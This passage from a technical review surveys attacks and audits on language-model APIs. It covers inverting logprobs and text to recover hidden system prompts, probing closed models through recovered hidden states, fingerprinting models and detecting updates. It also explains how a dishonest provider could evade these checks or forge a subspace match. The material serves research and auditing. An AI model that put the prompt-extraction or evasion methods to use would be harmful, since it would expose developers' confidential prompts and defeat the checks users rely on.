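PILS does much worse on system prompts, the most obvious target, than on ordinary instructions. The paper scores these tests by token F1, which combines the share of guessed tokens that appear in the true prompt with the share of true tokens that appear in the guess. The best inverter scores 88.9 on ordinary instructions. On a set of prompts that assign the model a role, it scores 38.3, against 25.3 for O2P on the same model. On real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, it scores 34.1 against 32.2, a difference well within the margin of error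 for a test set of 29 prompts. Further training on 50 examples of each kind raised the PILS scores to 50.7 on the role prompts and 43.7 on the GPT Store prompts.

The paper attributes this to developers training chat models not to reveal system prompts. Prompt length may also matter, since most of the training prompts came from a collection that averages about 21 words per prompt, while system prompts often run to hundreds. PILS also had less text to use than O2P in this test. Its input was one answer to the question "Who are you?", while O2P used four questions that produce 64 sentences about the model and its uses.

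Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert than Llama 2 Chat. With 16 steps in training and 32 in testing, PILS recovered 32.6% of ordinary instructions and 21.6% of code prompts from Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 45.4% and 56.7% from Llama 2 Chat. The paper suggests that Meta's more thorough safety and instruction training is responsible. But the Llama 3 inverter trained for 50 passes over the data and the Llama 2 inverter for 100, which may account for some of the difference.

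Transfer to a different model is the weakest point, and the high cost of training makes it an important one. L2T can transfer only between models with the same vocabulary. PILS gets around this by using the tokens that two models share. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, a model from a French company, have 24,184 tokens in common. For each Mistral output, the attacker looks for the Llama hidden state x whose logits for the shared tokens are closest to Mistral's:

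$$W_{\text{shared}}\, x \approx \ell_{\text{shared}}$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with 24,184 equations and 4,096 unknowns. The attacker then computes the distribution Llama would produce from x and gives the log-ratios of that distribution to the inverter.

The equations have no exact solution, because Mistral's output subspace differs from Llama's. The fit keeps only the part of Mistral's output that Llama could also have produced. PILS gets a token F1 of 37.7 on ordinary instructions and 43.1 on code, compared with 61.0 and 69.9 for O2P. The paper speculates that PILS learns features specific to its target, while an inverter that sees only text has to learn more general ones. This seems right, because the PILS inverter reads the hidden state through one particular matrix A, and a different model has both a different A and different hidden states.

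Results are mixed for transfer between models in the same family. In transfer from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B, PILS scored higher than L2T on ordinary instructions (47.4 vs. 43.6) and code (48.0 vs. 37.3) but lower on the Anthropic questions (23.8 vs. 32.5).

O2P also recovers few prompts word for word after a transfer. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 7% for Mistral, down from 21% for Llama 2 Chat. But the prompts it produces usually mean much the same as the originals, which is enough for someone who wants to copy an app.

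### Have text-only inverters caught up?

Text-only methods have a practical advantage because every provider has to return text. They have also improved since O2P. Ye and colleagues train only a small encoder, which turns the text into vectors, and use the target model as the decoder. Their method beat earlier ones by an average of 4.8 BLEU points and needed 80% less data for comparable performance. But it requires the target's weights, so it doesn't work on a closed model.

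Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) recover prompts from text alone in *PTP*, short for previous-token prediction. Their inverter is a language model that reads an answer from the last token to the first, then continues backwards into the prompt. To train it, they start the target model from each token in its vocabulary, let it write 256 tokens, and reverse the results. For Qwen3-0.6B, this comes to about 38 million tokens per pass through the vocabulary. They then fine-tune the inverter on 400 real prompts and the target's answers. At test time, it needs one answer, while O2P needs 64.

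They report an exact match of 64.8% for Qwen3-0.6B Chat on 100 test prompts, compared with 25.4% for the best version of O2P. The 64.8% is higher than anything PILS achieved on Llama 2 Chat, but it almost certainly measures something else. A prompt that matches exactly has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 can't be lower than the percentage of exact matches, yet the reported F1 is 63.6. The results for Llama 2 7B Chat have the same problem, with an exact match of 17% and a token F1 of 12. The "exact" figure may be the share of individual tokens that are correct, which is much easier to raise than the share of whole prompts.

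The targets and test prompts also differ, and Suhail and colleagues describe PILS but don't test against it. Llama 2 7B Chat is the only target that both papers use. On it, PTP scores 17% and PILS scores 51.1%, even though PTP's measure seems to be more lenient. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PTP, because its inverter used Qwen's vocabulary for this target and exact recovery depends on having the target's tokenizer.

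PTP does better on the chat version of Qwen (64.8%) than on the base version (35.1%), whereas the earlier methods L2T, O2P and PILS all do better on base versions of Llama 2. A base model's answer can drift away from the prompt, and an inverter that reads a single answer has no other information about the prompt.

The published evidence doesn't show that text-based methods have caught up with logprob-based ones at recovering exact prompts, though nobody has compared PILS and PTP directly. On Mistral, which neither inverter trained on, O2P was already ahead of PILS. Logprob-based methods may also have room to improve, since PILS uses a T5 with only 222 million parameters. When Morris and colleagues increased the size of their inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters, its BLEU rose from 38.5 to 47.8. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) optimised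 candidate inputs directly against GPT-2's last-layer hidden states and concluded that those states are as sensitive as the original text.

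## Probing closed models through hidden states recovered from probabilities

PILS needs a large network and two million training prompts because it has to write out a whole prompt. Many questions about a hidden state have a much shorter answer, such as whether the statement the model has just read is true, or what topic a text is about. Researchers who have a model's weights answer these questions with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on hidden states to detect one property. The language model itself stays unchanged. Most probes are linear, which means that they give each entry of h a weight and add up the results:

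$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here w is the probe's own list of d weights, not a row of W, and b is a constant. For example, a positive score can mean "true" and a negative score "false".

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) gives a typical example. The probe takes the hidden state at the last token of a programming task, before the model has written any code, and predicts whether the code will pass its tests. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, is 0.881. Guessing gives 0.5, and a classifier given only the prompt length gets 0.657.

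Someone with only API access to a model has the vector r = Ah, where A is an unknown matrix, instead of the hidden state h. This matters less for a linear probe than one might expect.

### Why a linear probe survives the unknown matrix

Since h = A⁻¹r, any weighted sum of the entries of h is also a weighted sum of the entries of r:

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot (A^{-1} r) = (A^{-\top} w) \cdot r$$

The matrix A^(−⊤) is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose h = (1, 2), the rows of A are (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the probe's weights are w = (3, −1). The score on h is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. The recovered vector is r = Ah = (4, 2), and the new weights are A^(−⊤)w = (1.5, −2.5). The score on r is 1.5 × 4 − 2.5 × 2 = 1.

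The outsider can't compute the new weights without A, but they can train a probe on r directly. They send the API prompts whose labels they know, recover r for each one, and fit the probe to those vectors. Every linear classifier of h has a counterpart that gives the same scores on r, so the best possible linear probe on r is as good as the best one on h. A fixed bias vector on the logits only shifts r by a constant, which b absorbs. PILS also recovered prompts from these vectors without learning A, which shows that they hold a lot of information.

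But the argument only shows that a good probe exists, and training may not find it. If d = 4,096 and there are 1,000 labelled examples, some set of weights will almost always classify all the training examples correctly, even if the labels are random. The training data alone therefore can't determine which weights will work on new examples. Researchers handle this by adding a penalty that favours some weights over others, but the unknown matrix changes which weights the penalty favours.

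### What the matrix distorts

The usual penalty is on the length of w. The probe in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid s_i) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

where the first term measures how badly the probe predicts the label y_i of each sentence s_i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, the weights (3, −1) and (3, 1) both have a squared length of 10, so the penalty treats them equally. Their counterparts on the recovered vectors are (1.5, −2.5) and (1.5, −0.5), with squared lengths of 8.5 and 2.5. A penalised probe on r therefore prefers the second, for no reason except the choice of A.

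Recovery also changes the angles and distances between hidden states, just as extraction changes the angles between the rows of the output layer. The hidden states (2, 2) and (1, 3) are both at a distance of 1 from (1, 2), but after recovery one is at a distance of 2 and the other 1.41. So an outsider can't use cosine similarity or nearest neighbours to judge which prompts the model treats alike.

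Some probes depend on angles in ways that are easy to miss. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) includes a probe whose weights are the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones. If that difference is (3, −1), the same calculation on recovered vectors gives weights of (5, −1), but the weights that would preserve the original scores are (1.5, −2.5). The hidden state (1, 4) then scores +26 instead of −1, so the probe classifies the statement as true instead of false.

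Researchers also use feature dictionaries, long lists of directions from which they can build any hidden state by adding a few together. Each direction ideally stands for one recognisable feature. An outsider can't apply an existing dictionary to r because the dictionary's directions are for h. A probe from another model has the same problem, and the more serious one that the other model's hidden states are different.

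An outsider can in principle narrow A down to a rotation or reflection, as described in the section on extracting the output layer. This would restore much of the list, even without identifying which rotation or reflection it was.

| Analysis | Unknown general A | Unknown rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe without a penalty | Works | Works |
| Cosine similarities and distances | Distorted | Restored |
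| Probe with a penalty on the length of w | Distorted | Restored |
| Probe from the difference of two averages | Distorted | Restored |
| New feature dictionary trained on the recovered vectors | Distorted | Mostly restored |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute weights | Distorted | Still distorted |
| Probe or dictionary from another model | Fails | Fails |

Rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them but mixes each vector's entries. It therefore still distorts any operation that treats entries separately, including the common step of rescaling each entry to the same spread before training.

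An outsider who has only a general A can avoid some of this by whitening the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. After whitening, h and r differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a probe with a length penalty gives the same scores on either. Whitening needs more examples than dimensions, though. With fewer, it puts all the training examples at the same distance from each other, which removes most of what a probe could learn from. Whitening also magnifies measurement errors in directions where the vectors vary little.

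### The last layer against the middle ones

Even a perfect recovery gives only the last layer's hidden states. Probing studies usually find that middle layers work better, which makes sense because the last layer's hidden state is used only to predict the next token, while those from earlier layers also supply information for later tokens.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, report probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with a prompt that was neutral, told it to be truthful or told it to deceive, and the probes predicted whether the prompt called for the answer "True" or "False". They tested the probes on topics left out of training. One probe was ordinary logistic regression. The other, TTPD, estimates a general truth direction separately from the effect of whether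 a statement contains "not".

| Probe | Prompt | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Truthful | 16 | 77.2% | 64.6% |
| Logistic regression | Neutral | 21 | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| Logistic regression | Deceptive | 16 | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| TTPD | Truthful | 17 | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| TTPD | Neutral | 16 | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| TTPD | Deceptive | 15 | 80.4% | 77.9% |

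Only one of the six gaps is large. The logistic regression scores varied by four to five points between test splits, and choosing the best of 32 layers after seeing the results also makes the middle layers look better than they are. Using the last layer probably loses a few points in most cases. But TTPD, which loses least, classifies by a direction that it estimates from the hidden states, so it would need correcting for A, as the difference of averages would.

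Other studies disagree on the size of the gap. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. Some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. Some of these tasks depend on distances between vectors, so the figures may be less relevant to linear probes. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports that accuracy peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covers. But in *DePass* (2025), the accuracy of truthfulness probes on Llama and Qwen models rises with depth and often exceeds 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

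Having only one layer also rules out combining probes from several. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of probes at different layers to predict whether a model will answer truthfully. This gave the best AUC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

The choice of layer can matter even when a probe's accuracy looks perfect. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements are nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10 they get the negated versions almost exactly backwards, marking true statements as false. The problem disappears in the middle layers. A researcher with the weights who notices this failure can try another layer, but an outsider can use only the last one.

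### A test on the final logits of open models

The most relevant evidence comes from *What do your logits know?* by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026). They gave three open vision-language models computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects and asked questions like "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They trained linear probes to predict other facts about the picture, such as the sphere's size or the number of other objects. Some probes used hidden states and others used the final logits of a fixed set of tokens. Up to the softmax constant, those logits are entries of Ah, so the logit probes are very close to what an outsider would train.

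These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The last column is the probe's average error in estimating the number of other objects.

| Input to the probe | Colour of the named object | Size of the named object | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| 500 to 600 final logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Same tokens, but only the top 20 logits visible | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |
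| Two final logits ("Yes" and "No") | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

A few hundred final logits were almost as good as the best hidden layer for facts about the object in the question. For the other objects, accuracy on colour, size, material and shape was 11 to 16 points lower, and it fell to chance for two of the four properties. Part of this loss may come from using fewer tokens than the model has dimensions, since 600 log-ratios can't contain everything in a hidden state several times as long. Fedzechkina and colleagues also compared hidden layers and found that the best one was usually in the middle, with the last layer typically comparable.

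Their probes used a length penalty, so the distortion from A didn't ruin them, at least with thousands of training examples. The row with the top 20 logits shows why it helps to recover the same tokens every time. Each prompt in that test revealed a different set of tokens, and the researchers filled each gap with the smallest visible logit. This broke the linear relation to h, and accuracy on colour fell from 85% to 48%.

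### What an outsider can read, and what they can't change

An API that returns logprobs for generated tokens lets an outsider recover the hidden state at the last input token, where the code-correctness probe and the probes of Long and colleagues operate. Recovering later states requires an API that accepts the start of an answer and continues it. If the API accepts raw text, an outsider can also recover states in the middle of a prompt. A model's state at the tenth token doesn't depend on the eleventh, so the outsider can cut the text off after ten tokens and request the next one. A chat API usually prevents this by adding its own tokens after the user's text.

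Recovering the hidden state at another position in a text costs an outsider as much as recovering one from a new example. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a text classifier that averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a text and does slightly better than one that uses only the last. For a text of 100 tokens, the average would cost an outsider 100 times as much as the last hidden state alone.

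A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models, describes probing as a test of what a classifier can decode, not of what causes the model's behaviour. Researchers with the weights can change a hidden state in a middle layer and see whether the answer changes, but an outsider can't change the state at any layer. Outsiders who know the output subspace can compute every log-ratio from r, so they could calculate how a different last-layer state would alter the next token's probabilities. But the model uses that state only to produce those probabilities, so the calculation wouldn't show whether the model relied on the property to reach its answer.

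### The cost of a probe

To probe gpt-3.5-turbo as it was in early 2024, an outsider with 1,000 labelled examples might collect 4,600 logprobs for each. At four logprobs per call, that takes 1,150 calls per example, or 1.15 million in total. If each example is 100 tokens long, a call uses about 108 tokens and the data costs about $70. The figure based on the earlier cost table is only about $6 because the table assumes very short prompts, with nine tokens per call. At 1,000 calls a minute, collecting the data would take 19 hours.

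A thousand examples may be too few. When Fedzechkina and colleagues varied the size of their training set, performance began to level off at around 5,000 queries, although 100 were enough to beat chance. Five thousand examples would take 5.75 million calls and cost about $350.

Using the probe costs money too, because each new text needs another 1,150 calls. An outsider could cut this to 125 to 150 calls by measuring only 500 to 600 tokens, as in the Apple experiment. However, Fedzechkina and colleagues chose the tokens with the highest logits anywhere in their training data. An outsider would have to approximate that list, perhaps by collecting the top tokens for many prompts.

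### The nearest published work

No published study appears to have trained a probe on hidden states recovered from a closed model's API. The algebra and results on open models suggest that it would work. Training is probably the weakest step, because learning from 1,000 examples in 4,600 distorted dimensions is much harder than the setting where the algebra guarantees equal results.

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, come closest to this kind of probing. They trained linear classifiers on outputs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, using the top five logprobs as one kind of input. These logprobs aren't a recovered hidden state, because the five tokens differ between prompts. Classifiers using them still detected, with 90% accuracy, whether a hidden system prompt had told GPT-4o-mini to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly.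 On school mathematics problems, classifiers using the same kind of input were barely better than chance at predicting whether the model's answer was right, with an AUC of 0.55.

They also compared two kinds of classifier on open Llama 3 models, one that takes the whole next-token distribution as input and one that takes a hidden state at the last token. The AUCs were within 2.5 points of each other in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were all three models on Natural Questions, a set of open-ended factual questions, where the hidden-state classifier scored 5 to 9 points higher. This suggests that complete outputs are usually about as useful to a linear classifier as a hidden state, though the comparison didn't involve recovering hidden states through an API.

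The paper's main method is an alternative to probing. After the model answers, it is asked about 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and a linear classifier is trained on the probability of "yes" for each. This takes about 50 calls per example instead of 1,150. On Natural Questions, the method reached an AUC of 0.95 for the largest Llama 3 model, compared with 0.71 for the hidden state. The advantage was much smaller on closed models. For GPT-4o-mini, the follow-up questions got 0.68 on the same benchmark and the top-five logprobs got 0.55, but on another set of questions the logprobs were slightly ahead, 0.74 to 0.71. Someone who only wants to predict whether a closed model's answers are right should probably try the follow-up questions first. Recovered states would be more useful for studying properties of the model that its answers to questions don't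 reveal.

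## Identifying models and their updates by the output subspace

The output subspace depends only on W, which differs between models, so an outsider can use it to check which model produced an output and whether a provider has changed its model.

### Testing a single output

Suppose an outsider has stored d outputs of a known model as the columns of the matrix M. (For an open model they can use W instead, after subtracting the reference token's row from every row.) For a new output with log-ratios r, they find the weights x that bring Mx closest to r and measure the gap that remains:

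$$\text{residual} = \min_x \lVert r - Mx \rVert$$

Finding x is an ordinary least-squares problem. If the output came from the model, the residual is zero apart from rounding errors. In the toy model, the stored outputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 0, 1) span the plane where the third log-ratio is the sum of the first two. The output (3, 4, 7) lies on this plane, so its residual is zero. The nearest point on the plane to (1, 2, 5) is about (1.67, 2.67, 4.33), which leaves a residual of about 1.15.

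The outsider has to measure more than d log-ratios, because adjusting d weights can fit any d log-ratios perfectly, whichever model they came from. In the toy model, an outsider who sees only the first two log-ratios, 1 and 2, can't tell (1, 2, 3) from (1, 2, 5). Every log-ratio beyond d adds an independent check, so with d = 4,096, measuring 4,200 log-ratios gives 104 checks.

The stored outputs need to cover only the same 4,200 tokens, so the test is much cheaper than recovering the whole subspace. At four logprobs per call, each output takes 1,050 calls. At the price per call in the earlier cost table, the 4,096 stored outputs would cost about $22, and each later check about half a cent.

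The outsider also doesn't need to know the prompt behind the output, as Finlayson and colleagues point out.

### Why another model's outputs don't fit

Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space meet in a line. Suppose that in a second toy model, the third log-ratio is always twice the first plus the second. The two models share only the outputs whose first log-ratio is 0, such as (0, 2, 2). Any other output from one model lies outside the other's plane.

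In general, two unrelated d-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space share 2d − n dimensions. If 2d is no larger than n, they share only the origin, which is the output where all tokens are equally likely. Pythia-70M has d = 512 and V = 50,304, so 2d is 1,024 and n is 50,303, and two unrelated models of this size share only that output. If the outsider measures only slightly more than d tokens, the subspaces overlap heavily, but an output from the wrong model would still have to pass every extra check by chance.

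Outputs that nearly fit another model's subspace aren't a problem either. A random subspace of 512 dimensions contains about 1% of the squared length of a random vector in 50,303 dimensions, so the residual is about 99.5% of the vector's length. Real models have more in common than random vectors and subspaces do. For example, they all learn which tokens are rare. But the residual only has to be distinguishable from tiny rounding errors and, if the outsider assembles each output from many calls, from the variation between calls.

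Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on the Pythia models, whose developers published the weights saved at many points in training (checkpoints). They took an output from Pythia-70M at training step 120,000 and fitted it to the subspaces of various Pythia checkpoints. Only the checkpoint that produced the output gave a low residual. The checkpoints just before and after it gave high residuals, as did those of similar models.

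Neighbouring checkpoints are the hardest comparison, because W changes little between them. But the experiment used models the researchers could run themselves, so it doesn't show how well the test works on a noisy commercial API.

### Reading an update from the subspace

An outsider who repeats the measurements over time can also learn something about what a provider has changed. Finlayson and colleagues propose the following interpretations.

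| Logits | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

In three incidents in 2025, Grok answered users on X under modified system prompts. Chauvin and colleagues attribute two of the incidents to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. An outsider with access to full outputs would have seen the logits change but stay in the same subspace, because a system prompt affects only the hidden state h.

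Each observation has more possible causes than the table suggests. Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits. If they quantise every layer except W, the subspace stays the same, and the change looks like a new hidden prompt. If they quantise W too, rounding shifts every row slightly and the whole subspace changes, as it would after full fine-tuning or a switch to another model. The size of the residual might distinguish these cases, because rounding W changes the outputs much less than replacing the model does.

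### Detecting LoRA updates

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper and very common alternative that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. If a developer applies it to the output layer, the new layer is

$$W' = W + EF$$

where E has V rows and r columns, F has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With V = 100,000, d = 4,096 and r = 16, W has 410 million entries, while E and F together have 1.7 million.

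The new logits are W′h = Wh + E(Fh). The first term lies in the old subspace and the second is a weighted sum of the r columns of E, so the old and new outputs together span at most d + r dimensions. In this example that limit is 4,112, whereas the outputs of two unrelated models would span 8,192.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested detecting LoRA updates by collecting d outputs before the update and d after it, then searching for matrices W, E and F that could have produced both sets. They left finding an efficient algorithm for this search to future work.

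An outsider who only wants to know whether such an update happened can skip the search, add new outputs to the stored ones, and track the numerical rank. After a LoRA update, the rank stops rising after about r new outputs, whereas after full fine-tuning it rises with nearly every new output until it reaches 2d.

Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use a count of this kind to help developers recognise stolen copies of their models, including copies that the thief has fine-tuned. The developer keeps W, queries the suspect model, measures how far its outputs lie from the subspace of W, and counts how many dimensions they add to it.

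Yang and Wu tested the method on Gemma, an open model from Google with d = 2,048 and V = 256,000. They fine-tuned copies on two datasets using LoRA at ranks 16, 32 and 64, applying it to the attention layers in some copies and to the output layer in others. They also tested a newer version with the same structure but different training, which they call Gemma-2. They collected 300 outputs from each model.

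| Suspect model | Average distance from Gemma's subspace | Dimensions added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA on the attention layers | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA on the output layer | 670,000 to 760,000 | 11 to 22 |
| Gemma-2 | 550,000 | 300 |

The extra dimension in the first two rows comes from the softmax constant. The 300 for Gemma-2 is the number of outputs, since each one added a dimension. With 3,000 outputs, the count levelled off at 2,052, close to d.

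Yang and Wu call the distances Euclidean, but they are probably squared distances. A Euclidean distance of 550,000 over 256,000 tokens would mean a typical logit was off by more than 1,000, which is implausibly large. If 550,000 is the squared distance, the distance is 742, or about 1.5 per logit. Either way, the distance is far larger for a different subspace than for a matching one.

The number of added dimensions can show which models are related, but the distance can't, since the copies with LoRA on the output layer were further from Gemma than Gemma-2 was. The number doesn't reveal the LoRA rank r, though, since with r = 64 it was only 11 on one dataset and 22 on the other. Yang and Wu attribute the low counts to fine-tuning's tendency to change weights in only a few independent directions.

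Their published pseudocode seems to omit a step. It counts the outputs that lie outside the original subspace, which would give a number near 300 for LoRA on the output layer. To get 11 to 22, the program must have added each such output to the subspace before testing the next one.

This count is the closest thing to the algorithm that Finlayson and colleagues asked for, and no later one seems to have appeared. An outsider could in principle run it on a closed model without W, because d stored outputs span the same subspace.

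A more serious limitation is that the method detects LoRA updates only if they change the output layer. It could not distinguish the original Gemma from Yang and Wu's copies with LoRA on the attention layers, and developers often apply LoRA only to those layers. Most LoRA updates would therefore look like a new hidden prompt.

### Evading the test and forging a match

A fine-tuned model can have the same output subspace as its parent, so an outsider who checks only the subspace can miss the change. The shared subspace does help the outsider trace a model's origin. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a hidden prompt to disguise an open model and sells access to it, although the model's licence forbids commercial use. The outputs would still lie in the open model's subspace.

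A match is good evidence that the company uses the known W, but a mismatch doesn't rule this out. Finlayson and colleagues note that a dishonest company can fine-tune the copy slightly to avoid detection. Yang and Wu's dimension count can still identify a copy after a LoRA update, but not after a small change to every entry of W, because random noise in W can add as many as d dimensions and make the copy look like an unrelated model.

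The size of the residual might still reveal such a copy. If the noise changes the logits by about 0.1%, the outputs remain within about 0.1% of the old subspace, much closer than those of an unrelated model. But LoRA on the output layer moved Gemma's outputs at least as far as switching to Gemma-2 did, so a company could probably hide the model's origin from this check too by fine-tuning W a little more.

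Anyone who knows the subspace can also fake a match by running any model and replacing each output with the nearest point in the target's subspace. In the toy model, (1.67, 2.67, 4.33) would replace (1, 2, 5). Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this with four open models while testing a signature that is harder to forge. They worked with the tokens common to all four, much as PILS does when it transfers between models.

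Forgery is easiest with open models, because their W is public. A provider that claims to serve a large open model could run a smaller one and adjust its logprobs to fit the large model's output subspace. The text would still come from the smaller model, so an auditor would need to check the text as well.

### Tracking a few logprobs

The subspace test also requires logprobs for thousands of tokens, but most APIs return none. Chauvin and colleagues sent a test query to 710 working endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of these, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, with between 5 and 20 per output token.

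Five logprobs are enough to detect a change. Chauvin and colleagues' method, logprob tracking, repeatedly sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output. For each token in the returned lists, they average its logprob over ten queries before a suspected change and over ten after it, then average the differences over all the tokens. To see whether noise could explain the result, they repeatedly shuffle the 20 queries into two random groups and check how often the difference is as large.

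Logprob tracking was tested on 290 modified copies of five small open models, produced by fine-tuning, adding noise or deleting weights. It had an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on the accuracy of answers to 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a test based on sampled text. Sampling once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 for logprob tracking, $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the sampled text.

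Logprob tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, the smallest deletion in the experiment, while the sampled-text test was reliable only once half the weights were deleted. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA updates, which change the weights much less. After 16 training steps, the total change to a small Qwen model was about 1,400 times smaller with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA on the attention layers is therefore hard to detect with logprob tracking, and it is impossible to detect from the subspace alone.

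Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four the researchers contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

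Logprob tracking can't distinguish a new model from a new hidden prompt or different server software. Providers could also interfere with it by recognising the query and returning stored answers, or by refusing to produce the short outputs it uses. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Prompts that put two tokens in a tie

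*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) gets similar results without logprobs, using prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, small random variations on the server decide which token comes out, so repeated queries give different answers. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same answer.

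To find such prompts, they send random one-token prompts three times each and keep those that give more than one answer. They query each of these 50 times to establish a baseline. A later check uses five of the prompts, three times each. If a prompt has two equally likely output tokens, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same answer all three times. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000, so that result is strong evidence that the model has changed.

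On a larger set of modified models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.2 a year for hourly checks. The sampled-text test reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The $0.14 for logprob tracking is not directly comparable with the $2.2 because it pays for only one query an hour, so collecting the ten new queries for a test takes ten hours. Ten queries every hour would cost about $1.40.

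About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one tied prompt. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches a public notice from Together AI, which hosts open models, that it began sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one on 29 January 2026. The other seven have no direct confirmation.

### Comparing sampled text

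Logprob tracking and tied prompts compare an endpoint with its own earlier outputs, so they can't show that a provider served the wrong model from the start. Detecting this requires a reference, usually the published weights of an open model.

The sampled-text test in these comparisons comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). It uses about ten API completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts, and the same number from the reference model. For any two completions of the same prompt, it counts the positions where the tokens agree. On average, completions from different sources agree as often as completions from the same source if the models are the same, and less often if they differ.

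In the median case, the test detected quantised and watermarked models 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and 11 failed. Some endpoints' outputs differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's outputs would have.

Later audits found the method weaker. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) report that it detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often close to the 5% expected by chance. They also trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals. These were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing, although the same type of classifier can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model what it is doesn't help either, since models can rarely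 state their own size or precision correctly, and a hidden prompt can make them give another model's name.

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, or by using the advertised model whenever a query looks like part of an audit. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The auditor sends an ordinary user question to the API once and generates many answers to it on a local copy of the advertised model. They score each answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then find where the API answer's score falls among the local scores.

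If the API runs the advertised model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over many questions the positions spread out evenly. If the positions cluster, the API is running something else. With the same number of API calls, this test detected substitutions more often than Gao and colleagues' test in every scenario Zhu and colleagues tried. The test requires the model's weights, so it can't audit GPT or Claude models.

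For closed models, the official API can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer the same models. It found that one provider's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" differed from the official versions on both the mathematics and the science questions.

### When an honest provider looks dishonest

A difference in text doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own temperature, limits on unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. A test that compares an endpoint with a single reference setup can mistake any of these choices for a substitution.

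*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how often this happens with a text-only audit. With 80 samples, the audit flagged 78% of swaps to a different model and 8% of slight temperature changes. But it flagged 60% of cases where the same model ran at temperature zero, and 61% where the same model used a different amount of reasoning before answering. A flag could therefore easily come from an honest provider that had changed a setting.

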